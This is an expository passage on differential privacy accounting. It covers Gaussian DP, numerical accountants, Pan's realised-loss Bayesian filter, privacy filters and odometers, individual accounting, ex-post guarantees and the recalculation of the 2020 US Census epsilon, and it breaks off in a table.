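### Gaussian differential privacy and numerical accounting

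An owner who knows what noise the mechanisms add can use more information than an epsilon for each answer. Gaussian differential privacy measures how well an attacker could distinguish two neighbouring datasets. If the attacker raises a false alarm with probability α, the chance of missing a real difference is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is also the best an attacker could do when trying to tell apart two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by μ. Gaussian noise has μ = Δ/σ, and the values of μ combine as

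μ_total = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²).

For Gaussian noise, the total μ describes the combined privacy loss exactly. Steinke gives the δ that corresponds to any ε, which in terms of μ is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

The 100 randomised responses are close to a mechanism with μ = 1. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an attacker could detect a real difference about 26% of the time. A pure guarantee of ε = 10 would permit a detection rate above 99.99%.

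*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows how much information an owner can discard by reporting only one pair of ε and δ. Its example is an image classifier trained in 2,000 steps, each with added noise. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reported pair with δ = 10^−5 implies that an attacker could identify at most 99.95% of the training records. The full calculation for the same training run lowers this limit to 61%.

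Gomez and colleagues also warn against comparing epsilons calculated at different deltas, because a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10^−9 can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^−5. They recommend reporting μ for this kind of training, where it reproduces the full calculation almost exactly. A pure epsilon, however, describes a single Laplace mechanism slightly better.

If the loss isn't close to normal, a computer can add up the distributions directly. *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The program first works out the probability of each possible loss from a single answer, for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets, and rounds the losses to a grid. It then calculates the distribution of the sum of k independent losses, using the fast Fourier transform to save time. The final step converts this distribution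 into a δ for any chosen ε:

δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L))].

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the same general approach in software accountants. They convert each guarantee into a form that composes well, combine the guarantees, then convert the result back into ε and δ.

A numerical accountant requires the distribution of the privacy loss, not just a list of epsilons. Rounding and cutting off the tails also introduce errors, which must stay much smaller than δ. Su and colleagues found the standard Fourier method unsuitable for the census because the required error tolerances were as small as 10^−35.

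### How long before an observer is 80% sure?

Kazan and colleagues apply their posterior bounds to a series of queries with ε = 0.05 each and a strong adversary whose prior is 50%. The upper limit on the adversary's posterior passes 80% after 28 queries under basic composition, 51 under advanced composition and 96 under optimal composition.

The adversary stays within these limits with a probability of at least 95%. The limit from basic composition always holds, because it follows from pure differential privacy. The other two counts also depend on δ, which Kazan and colleagues give as one in a million. At that value, their printed formulas produce only 26 queries for advanced composition and a count in the low 40s for optimal composition, so the figures of 51 and 96 appear to use a larger δ.

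All three counts come from upper bounds, so an adversary who has seen 96 answers may be far less than 80% sure. If the answers were repeated randomised responses to one question, it would take roughly 190 of them before the adversary had a 5% chance of ending up more than 80% sure. Even optimal composition gives a somewhat loose bound here, because converting the privacy loss into ε and δ, and then into a limit on the posterior, discards information about how the loss is distributed.

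In another example from Kazan and colleagues, an organisation publishes daily statistics about the users of a subscription service. Each release has ρ = 0.01, and the set of users stays roughly constant. The adversary again starts undecided. The table compares their 99% limits with the exact results for Gaussian noise, assuming that the target uses the service and affects each release as much as possible.

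| Days of releases | 99% limit on the posterior from zCDP | Exact 99% limit for Gaussian noise | Median posterior for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83% | 72% | 52% |
| 30 | 96% | 89% | 57% |
| 58 | just over 99% | 96% | 64% |

The two limits differ because of slack in the accounting, which the organisation could remove by using what it knows about the noise. Better accounting would not remove the difference between the exact limit and the median, because half of all possible outputs move the adversary's belief by no more than the median amount, while the 99% limit must also cover outputs that move it much more.

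### The assumed data and the real data

Every figure in the table still assumes that the target's record affects each release as much as possible, but real records often have less effect. Suppose the hospital counts the patients who take a certain drug, the patients over eighty, and the patients who meet both conditions, with ε = 0.1 for each count. An 85-year-old who takes the drug raises all three counts, so the assumption behind the sum of 0.3 holds for that patient. A 40-year-old who doesn't take the drug raises none of them, so an observer who already knows this patient's age and prescriptions learns nothing from the counts about whether the patient's record is in the data.

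Real observers who don't know the other patients' records also can't tell whether a high count comes from the target, the noise or another patient. But not knowing those records doesn't always protect the target, as Bailie and Gong showed with their example of an observer who expected unanimous answers.

Gomez and colleagues report that numerical accountants closely match the lower bounds from audits in which the attacker can choose the entire training dataset, which is often highly artificial. Such an attacker can achieve almost everything the calculated guarantee permits, so the calculated bound is nearly tight in those cases. If an attack on ordinary training data reveals much less, the cause may be the data, the attacker's limited knowledge, or a poor attack.

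## How can the loss from answers already given be measured?

Calculating the privacy loss from the answers a person has already given is more direct than measuring it with an attack. Anyone who knows the mechanism can calculate how probable those answers were for each value the person's record might have. The spread of these probabilities limits what any observer could have learned from the answers. Pan developed this method for the local model, in which a patient's phone, for example, might give noisy answers to a researcher's questions about a health record that never leaves the phone.

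### The learning limit

Under local differential privacy, a noisy answer about a patient's age must be almost as likely at one age as at another. The definition includes no explicit limit on what the answer could reveal about whether the patient has diabetes, which a researcher might infer from age. Pan therefore considers every statement f about the record, including statements that the record only makes more or less probable. Let Q(f) be an observer's confidence in f before seeing an answer y, and Q(f | y) their confidence afterwards. A mechanism provides an ε-learning limit for f if, for every prior and every answer,

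e^−ε ≤ Q(f | y) / Q(f) ≤ e^ε.

Pan proves that a mechanism satisfies ε-local differential privacy exactly when it provides this limit for all statements about the record. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the middle equals the probability of y if f is true, divided by the overall probability of y. Both are weighted averages of P(y | x), the probability of the answer when the record has the value x. Each average lies between the lowest and highest values of P(y | x), so the ratio cannot exceed the highest divided by the lowest, which local differential privacy keeps at or below e^ε. The lower limit follows similarly.

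For the converse, suppose some answer is more than e^ε times as likely for record a as for record b. If an observer was nearly certain of b beforehand, the answer multiplies their confidence in a by almost this ratio, as with the earlier ratio bound, so the learning limit fails.

The limit also holds for statements about other people or about facts missing from the record, but not for statements about the mechanism's own randomness. In the coin-toss survey, the observer who began at 10% saw a 30% chance that the person would say yes. Once the person says yes, the observer is certain of that reply, so their confidence in it has grown by a factor of 3.3, which exceeds the survey's limit of 3.

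### Realised privacy loss

For any particular answer, the highest likelihood divided by the lowest is the tightest limit that holds for every prior and every statement. Pan uses it to define the realised privacy loss, which in logarithmic form is

realised loss = ln [ max P(y | x) / min P(y | x) ],

where the maximum and minimum are taken over all possible records x. Pan's definition uses the plain ratio, without the logarithm. For several answers with independent noise, P(y | x) is the product of their separate probabilities.

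The formula contains no prior because it already covers the worst prior. It doesn't require the true record either, so the researcher can calculate the loss from the questions, the answers and a list of possible records. Adding records to the list can raise the result but never lower it.

The privacy loss in earlier sections compares two chosen datasets and can be positive or negative. The realised loss is the largest such loss over all pairs of possible records, so it is never negative and does not show whether an observer moved towards the truth or away from it. In the earlier example of 100 randomised responses at ε = 0.1, the mean signed loss was about 0.5, but the mean realised loss is about 0.9 because answers that mislead the observer also count.

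Pan's first example is a series of randomised responses with equal numbers of ones and zeros, which cancel out like the earlier yes followed by a no. If someone answers the coin-toss question four times and gives no, yes, yes and no, these answers have a probability of about 3.5% whichever answer is true. The plain ratio is therefore 1 and the realised loss is zero, although the summed guarantee is 4 ln 3, or about 4.4. Four answers split evenly about 21% of the time.

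In another example, the record X is a whole number from 0 to 10, and an analyst asks about X, X² and X³. The answer to the question about Xⁱ is 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.2(x/10)ⁱ, and otherwise 0. This probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so each question has an ε of ln 1.5. Suppose the answers are 1, 0 and 1.

| Record | Probability of 1 for X | Probability of 0 for X² | Probability of 1 for X³ | Product |
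|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.144 |

The products for the other records lie between those for 0 and 10, so the plain ratio is 0.144/0.096, or 1.5. Under the summed guarantee, the ratio could be as high as 1.5³, or 3.375. In logarithms, the realised loss is 0.41 out of a possible 1.22. The sum is still a correct worst-case bound, because three answers of 1 would have produced a ratio of 3.375.

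### Leakage in quantitative information flow

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how much a system's outputs reveal about a secret. It represents the system as a channel, a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each output. *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) pointed out an analogy with differential privacy: when ε = 0, all the rows are identical, so the output reveals nothing.

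This approach can describe attackers with different aims. A gain function g(w, x) gives the attacker's reward for taking action w when the secret is x. One attacker might be rewarded only for guessing a patient's exact age, and another for any guess within five years. Each chooses the action with the highest expected gain, and the leakage is the factor by which the answer raises that expected gain. Pan proves that the plain ratio is an upper limit on this factor for every gain function and every prior. To prove this, Pan treats each action as a statement that is true with probability g(w, x), then applies the limit on how much confidence in any statement can grow.

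In *Beyond Epsilon*, Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) use the same framework to compare mechanisms before anyone has answered. The largest leakage over all attackers, priors and outputs is exactly e^ε, but two mechanisms with the same ε can leak very different amounts to a realistic attacker. They found that some protocols usually considered optimal are no more private than their rivals against every attacker, and that others are strictly worse.

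*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian and Cervia, 2022) defines a measure of the same name that is closer to realised loss. It applies to a single output and uses the actual distribution of the secret instead of the worst possible prior. The formula in *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) amounts to replacing the lowest likelihood in Pan's ratio with the overall probability of the answer. If 10% of people in the coin-toss survey have a true answer of yes, a yes leaks ln 2.5, or about 0.92, while a no leaks about 0.07. The realised loss is ln 3, or about 1.10, in both cases. The smaller figures are more informative if the 10% is correct, but they can understate the leakage if it is wrong.

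### The Bayesian privacy filter and odometer

Pan uses the realised loss in a Bayesian privacy filter to decide how many questions a device may answer within a total budget ε.

1. Assign every possible record x a running likelihood P(x), which starts at 1.
2. When a question arrives, consider each answer it could produce. Multiply every P(x) by the probability of that answer for x, and divide the largest product by the smallest.
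3. If this ratio would exceed e^ε for any possible answer, reject the question without running it.
4. Otherwise, run the question, release the answer and update each P(x) with the probability of the answer that appeared.

The logarithm of the current ratio also serves as a privacy odometer, which measures the loss so far. Pan continues the example of X and its powers with a budget of 2 ln 1.5, or about 0.81. Adding up the losses from each question would exhaust this budget after two questions.

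| Question | Answer | Plain ratio | Odometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| X² | 0 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| X³ | 1 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| X⁴ | 1 | 2.25 | 0.81 |

The reading falls after the second answer because a 0 for X² is evidence for a small number, while the earlier 1 was evidence for a large one. Records 0 and 10 are then equally likely to have produced the two answers. The reading stays above zero because the two answers together make middle values, such as 5, slightly more likely.

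After the fourth answer, the filter rejects questions about X⁵ and higher powers. Pan overstates this by writing that the filter must now reject every question with an epsilon above zero. It would still accept a question that treated 0 and 10 alike and only slightly separated 4 from 5, because the ratio of the largest likelihood to the smallest would not change.

The simplified filter does reject every such question. It adds the new question's epsilon to the current reading and accepts the question only if the total is within the budget, so it doesn't have to check each possible answer in advance. But it assumes that the new question's worst case affects the same two records that produced the current reading, so it can refuse questions that the full filter would allow.

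Both filters keep their guarantee when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The probability of a complete exchange is the product of the probabilities of the analyst's choices and of the device's answers. The choices depend on earlier questions and answers but not directly on the record, so their probabilities cancel when we compare two possible records. This leaves the ratio of the answers' likelihoods, which the filter keeps at or below e^ε in every exchange that can occur. The analyst learns nothing further from a rejection, because they could have predicted it from the questions and answers so far. The argument does not require anyone to hold Bayesian beliefs, so readers who reject the Bayesian interpretation can still rely on the guarantee.

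For the same reason, the researcher can see the odometer reading without further privacy loss. This is not true of every measure that depends on the output. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) treats the reported epsilon as part of the output, because releasing it may also cause privacy loss.

The Bayesian filter uses more of the budget than summation does, so it permits more disclosure on average. Suppose a device repeatedly answers one yes-or-no question with ε = 0.1 and a total budget of 1. Under summation it stops after ten answers, when the realised loss averages about 0.25. Under the filter it stops when the numbers of yeses and nos differ by ten, which takes a little over 90 answers on average. If the analyst keeps asking until then, an observer who began 50% confident that the true answer is yes always ends about 73% or 27% confident. These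 are the limits for ε = 1, and they are the worst case under both rules.

### How many more questions does the filter allow?

Pan tested the filter on a simulated record of nine numbers, each between −1 and 1, with a total budget of 1.0 and ε = 0.1 for each question. Each question asked for a random linear combination of the nine numbers plus a constant, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The device replied with −1 or 1, and the chance of a 1 rose from 47.5% for the lowest true answer to 52.5% for the highest. Pan ran the experiment 50 times, sending questions each time until the filter rejected one. The filter accepted a median of 47 questions, whereas adding up the ε values would have allowed only 10.

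With logistic regressions, which turn the nine numbers into a probability between 0 and 1, the median was 21. Pan drew their coefficients from a much wider range, −10 to 10. The wider range probably explains part of the difference, because steep curves give most records a probability close to 0 or 1, which makes it easier for one record to fit nearly all the answers.

Summation is a fair baseline at this budget, since even optimal composition with a δ of one in a million allows only ten questions if it uses only their epsilons. But some of the improvement probably comes from looseness in the baseline, because no two records can be at opposite extremes for all of these random combinations at once. A calculation that used the questions themselves could recover that part without looking at any answers, and Pan does not measure it separately from the gain that depends on the answers.

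All the simulated runs used one record, with every number set to zero. At ε = 0.1, each answer is close to a coin toss whatever the record contains, so this choice may have made little difference. It could matter more with less noise, because the answers would then depend more strongly on the true values.

Pan's other test used mock health records containing age, sex, blood pressure and body mass index. Three logistic regressions predicted heart disease, stroke and diabetes, and a linear regression predicted hours of sleep. Pan trained the models on public datasets, but their predictions are not always plausible. For example, the predicted chance of heart disease for a 34-year-old woman with normal blood pressure is 94%. Each of the four questions had two possible answers and an ε of 1, for a total ε of 4.

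Across the 16 possible sets of answers, the realised loss ranged from 1.7 to 3.7, with a median of 2.46. Summing the guarantees gives 4, which overstates the loss from even the worst set by about 0.26. The rest of the gap between the summed guarantee and the realised loss depends on which answers appear.

Pan concludes that at least half of the group could answer further questions with a total ε of at least 1.54, the difference between 4 and 2.46. This doesn't follow directly, because the median counts all 16 sets equally, although some are much more likely than others for a given patient. Weighting the sets by probability still gives a median of 2.46 for each of the two mock patients whose predictions Pan lists. The result for the whole group would depend on everyone's records.

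### The cost of calculating the loss

Calculating the realised loss for the record with 11 possible values means updating 11 numbers after each answer. A record of nine continuous variables has infinitely many possible values, so a program has to search for the highest and lowest likelihoods.

Pan uses a branch-and-bound method. For the regressions in the experiments, the logarithm of each likelihood can be written as one convex (bowl-shaped) function minus another. Over a small range, the program substitutes a straight line for the curve that makes the problem difficult. The new problem is easy to solve, and its solution gives a safe bound on the true extreme. The program keeps splitting the range until the bound is close enough.

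The computation can grow exponentially with the number of questions, so Pan's simulations split the regressions into groups of ten and combined the groups' bounds. A different record can be the extreme case in each group, so the total can be too high but never too low. An exact calculation might therefore have allowed more than 47 linear questions. Pan recommends the method when privacy budgets are scarce enough to justify the computation.

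### Does the method extend to approximate differential privacy?

Pan also describes a filter for approximate differential privacy. An ordinary filter runs first, using only the questions' privacy guarantees and a budget of ε and δ. When it halts, the device checks the realised loss. If the loss is above ε, the device answers no more questions. Otherwise the Bayesian filter takes over and accepts each further question only if no possible answer would take the realised loss above ε.

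Pan gives no formal proof, and argues informally from a mistaken premise, that approximate differential privacy is equivalent to probabilistic differential privacy, in which δ limits the chance of a loss above ε. Pan cites Kasiviswanathan and Smith for this equivalence, but Kazan and colleagues point out that the probabilistic guarantee implies the approximate one and not the reverse.

The error invalidates Pan's claim that once the loss has passed ε, the filter could give any answer, even the true record, without breaking its guarantee. In the earlier example of Gaussian noise with variance 3, ε was ln 3 and δ was about 1.1%. If the record is either 0 or 1, the realised loss exceeds ln 3 nearly 7% of the time. If the filter then printed the record, it would rule out the other value with that probability, so the true δ would be at least six times the stated one.

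Pan's algorithm does not do this. It stops when the loss is above the cap, a choice Pan describes as one of good faith, and this is what preserves the guarantee. Let B be the set of exchanges in which the realised loss was above ε when the first stage ended. These exchanges go no further, so the ordinary filter's guarantee still applies to them. For any set S of complete exchanges and any two records x and x′,

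P(S ∩ B | x) ≤ e^ε × P(S ∩ B | x′) + δ.

In every exchange outside B, the final realised loss is at most ε, so

P(S \ B | x) ≤ e^ε × P(S \ B | x′),

where S \ B means the exchanges in S that are not in B. Adding the two lines gives the definition of approximate differential privacy for the whole exchange. The two-stage filter therefore meets its stated guarantee, provided that the ordinary filter does. What Pan cannot promise is that the realised loss will exceed ε with a probability of at most δ.

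The second stage is useful only for some kinds of noise. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, observe that the Bayesian filter would reject every question answered with Gaussian noise, because the loss from such noise has no upper limit. The device would then answer no more questions than under the ordinary filter alone. The second stage can allow more questions with randomised response, whose answers each have a bounded loss, but Pan's experiments test only the pure version. Taylor and colleagues also note that the pure filter can be used on a central database if neighbouring datasets replace possible records.

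## Can a database owner spend the part of the budget that was not realised?

Pan's Bayesian filter lets a phone answer extra questions when its earlier answers have revealed less than they could have. The hospital wants to do the same for its whole database. Suppose it has released 100 noisy counts with ε = 0.1 each. The epsilons sum to 10, but the average loss for a patient who belongs to every counted group is only about 0.5, so most of the budget seems unused.

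The hospital can usually find this smaller loss only by looking at the true records, so the loss figure, and any decision based on it, can disclose something about a patient. If it doesn't look, it has to consider every database it might have held, and with noisy counts at least one of them usually gives the full sum.

### The worst database for a set of noisy counts

Suppose a true count is c without a certain patient and c + 1 with that patient, and the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. A noisy answer y then gives a privacy loss of

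ln [P(y | c + 1) / P(y | c)] = ε(|y − c| − |y − c − 1|).

The loss is ε if y is at least c + 1, and −ε if y is at most c. Between c and c + 1, it rises linearly.

Suppose the hospital releases k such counts and every noisy answer is at least 1. Its database might have had no patients in any of the counted groups. If one person could belong to all the groups, adding that person would raise every true count from 0 to 1, and the loss for this pair of databases would be the full kε, as in Steinke's example. If the database could be large, answers below 1 don't reduce this worst-case loss, because the true counts could all be above the answers, which gives the full sum in the other direction.

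Asking the same question twice doesn't create a saving either. Suppose the two answers are 520 and 526. The losses cancel for an observer deciding between true counts of 522 and 523, but for one deciding between 400 and 401, both answers favour 401 and the loss is 2ε. The hospital could dismiss the second observer as badly misinformed only by using the true count.

Pan's savings came from answers that conflicted for every pair of possible records, but with noisy counts of overlapping groups, some possible database usually makes all the answers agree. The Bayesian filter therefore stops at the same point as simple addition would.

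### What the true data can give away

The hospital could instead calculate the loss by comparing its actual database with the same database minus one patient in the counted group. Suppose the true count is 523 and ε is 0.1. The loss is +0.1 if the noisy answer is 523 or more, and −0.1 if it is 522 or less. Anyone who sees both the answer and the loss learns whether the true count is higher than the answer.

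An answer between 522 and 523 is worse. If the hospital publishes an answer of 522.4 and a loss of −0.02, a reader can put both numbers into the formula and recover the true count of 523 exactly. At ε = 0.1, the noise puts the answer in this range about 4.8% of the time.

Keeping the figure secret isn't enough if the hospital uses it to decide which questions to answer. Suppose each patient has a budget of 0.3 and each question has ε = 0.1. The hospital deducts ε only from the budgets of the patients an answer counts, and it refuses a question if the answer would count a patient with no budget left. An observer who knows a description that fits only Jessie asks four times how many patients fit it and take a certain drug.

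The first three answers can multiply the observer's odds by at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, so an observer who began 50% sure that Jessie takes the drug can become at most 57% sure. But if she takes it, those answers have used up her budget and the hospital refuses the fourth question. If she doesn't, the hospital has deducted nothing from anyone's budget and answers the fourth question. The observer can therefore tell with certainty whether Jessie takes the drug by seeing whether the hospital answers.

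### Filters and odometers that use only public information

An owner can avoid such refusals by deducting each query's full epsilon from the budget, whatever the records contain. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) developed this approach for analysts who choose their epsilons as they go. Earlier composition theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing the previous answers, but the number of questions and their epsilons had to be fixed in advance. That requirement rules out even a simple plan such as asking for noisy counts until one exceeds a threshold, because nobody knows beforehand how many counts it will take.

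Rogers and colleagues defined the privacy filters and odometers that Pan later adapted. Their versions use only the epsilons and deltas of the queries. Those parameters may depend on earlier answers, but the analyst has already seen those answers, so the hospital can publish the parameters, the running total and the decision to stop. It must still hide the true counts and the noise it added.

Rogers and colleagues proved that adding up the epsilons gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. Putting the epsilons chosen so far into the advanced composition formula is not generally valid, because the privacy loss rises and falls as answers arrive, and an analyst who watches it can choose to stop just after an unusually large rise. A limit that holds with high probability after exactly 100 queries may fail much more often at some point along the way.

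This matters more for an odometer, which has to be right at every moment, than for a filter, which has to enforce only one cap. Rogers and colleagues proved that in some cases an odometer must report a looser limit than a filter could enforce. The extra factor grows no faster than √(log log n) for a database of n records. Ignoring constants, the factor is only about 1.6 for a million records, and the gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually is in practice.

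The original filter matched advanced composition only up to fairly large constants. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) removed those constants. For queries with pure differential privacy, its filter adds the next query to the total, computed with Steinke's version of advanced composition, and allows the query if the new total stays within the cap. The analyst no longer has to fix the epsilons in advance. With a cap of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the hospital can answer 349 queries at ε = 0.01, compared with 100 under simple addition. The paper also gives tighter odometers. Some are as tight as advanced composition at one preselected time, and others come close to it at all times.

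Some accounting methods are harder to turn into filters. f-differential privacy is a more detailed guarantee that describes the whole trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) proves that the natural filter for such guarantees is invalid when the analyst can choose everything as the analysis proceeds. Filters based on Rényi differential privacy, which limits the average of a chosen power of the probability ratio, are valid and need only addition.

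These filters save budget when an analyst chooses queries that use less of it or stops early, and the better formulas deduct less for a long series of queries. The filters don't restore any budget when the noise happens to reveal little, so the hospital uses the same amount whether the answer is 520 or 526.

### Individual accounting

A patient who belongs to none of the counted groups loses no privacy from the counts, whatever noise is added. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) showed how to use that patient's remaining budget without refusing a query in a way that reveals something about the data. The owner tracks each person's remaining budget separately. When the next query would exceed someone's budget, the owner leaves that person's record out and answers from the rest, without announcing the change.

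In Jessie's case, the fourth answer is then noise around zero whether or not she takes the drug.

| Rule | Fourth question if Jessie takes the drug | Fourth question if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Charge everyone for every question | Refusal | Refusal |
| Charge only counted patients, refuse if one runs out | Refusal | Noisy answer |
| Charge only counted patients, silently drop those who run out | Noise around 0 | Noise around 0 |

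Each patient's remaining budget is easy to calculate for counts with Gaussian noise. A query subtracts ρ = 1/(2σ²) from the budget of each patient it counts and nothing from anyone else's. If each patient has a ρ budget of 0.5 and the noise variance σ² is 10, each query subtracts 0.05 from a counted patient's budget. The hospital would have to stop after ten queries under ordinary accounting, but individual accounting lets it answer any number of queries, provided that it counts each patient no more than ten times.

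The privacy guarantee holds however many questions the analyst asks, but the answers may become less accurate. Feldman and Zrnic promise accuracy only for the people still in the analysis. In this example, the first ten answers include everyone. After that, patients with many diagnoses and prescriptions are likely to drop out first, because they match the most questions. A developer who asks about combinations of illnesses could get counts that omit the patients who have them, and the hospital can't simply disclose how many are missing.

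The hospital can publish the noisy answers, the rule and the common budget. It must hide the individual balances, the list of dropped patients and the exact length of that list, because they all depend on the true records. It can show a patient their own balance. This doesn't expose anyone else, because the balance depends only on that patient's record, the questions and the published answers.

The proof also relies on this independence between balances. Once the earlier answers are fixed, removing Jessie's record doesn't change whether any other patient is still in the analysis, so the two sets of remaining patients differ by at most her record. If she has already dropped out, the sets are identical, and the next answer has the same distribution with or without her record.

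The owner has to calculate each charge over all databases that could contain the person's record. For some statistics, the charge would be smaller if the owner used only the actual database, but Jessie's record could then affect other patients' balances. Removing her record might keep another patient in the analysis longer and change later answers, so she could keep losing privacy after she dropped out. For counts and sums with Gaussian noise, the two calculations give the same charge.

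Feldman and Zrnic also apply the method to model training. There is a limit on how far each training record can move the model at each step, but many records move it less. Training can continue past the point where ordinary accounting would stop it, using only the records that have budget left.

*Big Bird* (2025) describes how individual accounting is also used in Attribution, a web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to actions such as purchases. Each browser divides its data into periods, such as weeks, and keeps a budget for each one. When a purchase occurs, the browser deducts only from the budgets of periods in which it recorded a relevant advertisement. Most users therefore lose less budget than they would if every query reduced everyone's budget.

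### Guarantees that depend on the output

Ex-post privacy lets the owner state the epsilon after seeing the output. For every pair of neighbouring datasets, it requires

P(M(D₁) = ω) ≤ e^(ε(ω)) × P(M(D₂) = ω),

where ε(ω) is the figure reported with the output ω. The largest figure over all possible outputs is an ordinary epsilon that the owner could have stated in advance, as *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) points out.

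This helps when an analyst needs a given accuracy but doesn't know how much of the privacy budget it will use. The analyst can start with a noisy answer at ε = 0.1, then try again at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 until an answer is good enough. The full series would use 1.5. If the second answer is good enough, the series uses 0.3, and the owner can spend the other 1.2 on something else. The decision to stop must depend only on the published outputs, or on a further private test whose privacy loss the owner includes in the total.

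For a fixed set of Laplace counts, ex-post privacy saves none of the budget in the cases above, because the largest loss over all neighbouring databases is still the full sum. It helps with the series of attempts because a series that stops early has a smaller limit on its privacy loss than one that continues. A reader can tell which case applies without knowing anything about the true records.

Publishing a privacy loss figure that depends on the true input could disclose that input, just as the hospital's loss figure disclosed its true count. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) uses a version of ex-post privacy in which epsilon may depend on the true input as well as the output. Such an epsilon can describe a particular run more closely. An owner can use it for internal measurement, but should not publish it without a separate privacy analysis.

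That is why *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* counts the reported epsilon as part of the output. It also tests whether ex-post guarantees survive further processing of that output. The pure version survives, but the version that allows the loss to exceed the reported figure with probability δ does not, for the same reason that probabilistic differential privacy does not. The paper develops a Rényi version that survives and works with an adaptive form of Gaussian noise.

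### Past losses and future queries

An owner can measure the privacy loss so far using only the outputs that appeared, but authorising another query requires a limit that covers every output the query could still produce. In the series of attempts, an owner with 1.0 left in the budget can allow the first three, which together use at most 0.7, but can't promise the fourth in the hope that an earlier one will succeed.

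Taylor and colleagues show that, under approximate differential privacy, a rule that allows another query whenever its chance of taking the loss above ε is no more than δ fails because it does not count the risk from earlier queries. In their example, each query prints the true record with a probability of at most δ, and otherwise prints a blank. A blank reveals nothing, so the loss remains zero and the rule allows another query. If the probability is one in a million, the record has a 63% chance of appearing within a million queries, and it will eventually appear if the queries continue.

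Their own filter avoids this by determining whether to allow the next answer before the current one is known, assuming the analyst makes the worst possible request. It also fixes a maximum number of answers in advance and reserves part of δ for each.

Under the right conditions, a filter that sees past answers can allow far more of them than one that does not. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, constructed a process in which most answers reveal nothing and roughly one in a thousand causes a loss of at most ε. A filter that sees the answers can stop at the first loss. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−9, it allows at least 415 answers on average, excluding the longest runs (a share δ of the total), while a filter that knows only which mechanisms have run can average no more than 1.54. The second filter must account for two losses in a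 row, because their probability, around one in a million, is far above δ.

Taylor and colleagues prove that, even then, a deterministic filter that relies only on the accumulated loss and the rules for future releases cannot be both valid and useful for every process. With the blanks, for example, the loss is still zero and the future looks the same after each one, so such a filter must make the same decision forever. Counting the queries or adding some randomness to the decision to stop would allow the decision to change.

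The evidence for savings with ordinary noise is narrower. In a simulation of repeated counts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, Taylor and colleagues found that their look-ahead filter generally ran for longer than three filters that ignore the answers. However, it was slightly more likely than the best of those three to stop in the first few rounds. The simulation considered only two possible databases, which differed in one entry.

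The hospital would have to account for every count it might have held. For true counts of 0 and 1, a noisy answer of 500 gives a privacy loss of about 125. The look-ahead filter would then stop after the second answer at any reasonable epsilon, even if the true count were 500 and the answers had revealed almost nothing about anyone.

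## What did recalculating the 2020 US Census guarantee show?

A data owner can remove accounting slack without looking at the data or the answers, whereas budget that the answers happened not to use up is hard to reuse. The largest documented case of accounting slack is the 2020 US census. In June 2021, the Census Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for its redistricting file, the tables that states use to redraw electoral districts. A pure guarantee of that size would let an observer who started at even odds become so sure of a person's record that the chance of being wrong was only about one in 330 million. Researchers have since calculated much smaller values of ε for the same noise.

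### How the Bureau added noise

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that identify a person. From 1990 to 2010, it mainly used swapping, which randomly exchanges attributes between records. The Bureau later attacked its own 2010 tables, and *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* (2020) reports that the Bureau correctly reconstructed the records of up to 17% of the population, or 52 million people. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the Bureau then chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped this attack did.

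The 2020 system adds noise to counts for areas of every size, from the whole country down to single blocks, then adjusts the results to make them consistent. The noise comes from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which takes only whole-number values, with probabilities proportional to the height of a normal curve.

Su and colleagues describe how the Bureau divided the budget for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, a later and more detailed release. The file has ten sets of counts at each of eight geographic levels, on subjects such as age, race and household type. A person lives in only one block, and each block belongs to at most one area at each level. One record therefore affects at most 80 sets of counts, although the file covers millions of blocks. The ρ values of those 80 sets add up to 4.9622.

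Under the Bureau's replacement convention, one record can change two counts in a set by 1 each, so Δ² is 2 and ρ is 1/σ². In the allocation that Su and colleagues print, most sets of state counts have a ρ of 0.0999, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 3. Each set of block counts has a ρ of 0.0011, or a standard deviation of about 30. The block counts together use about 0.2% of the budget.

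### Where 19.61 came from

Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, traced the announced figure through the Bureau's documents and code. The redistricting file has separate budgets for tables about people and tables about housing units. The Bureau converted both budgets into epsilons using a δ of 10^−10.

| | People | Housing units | Both |
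|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2.56 | 0.07 | 2.63 |
| ε in the budget document | 17.14 | 2.47 | 17.44 |
| ε in the press release | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

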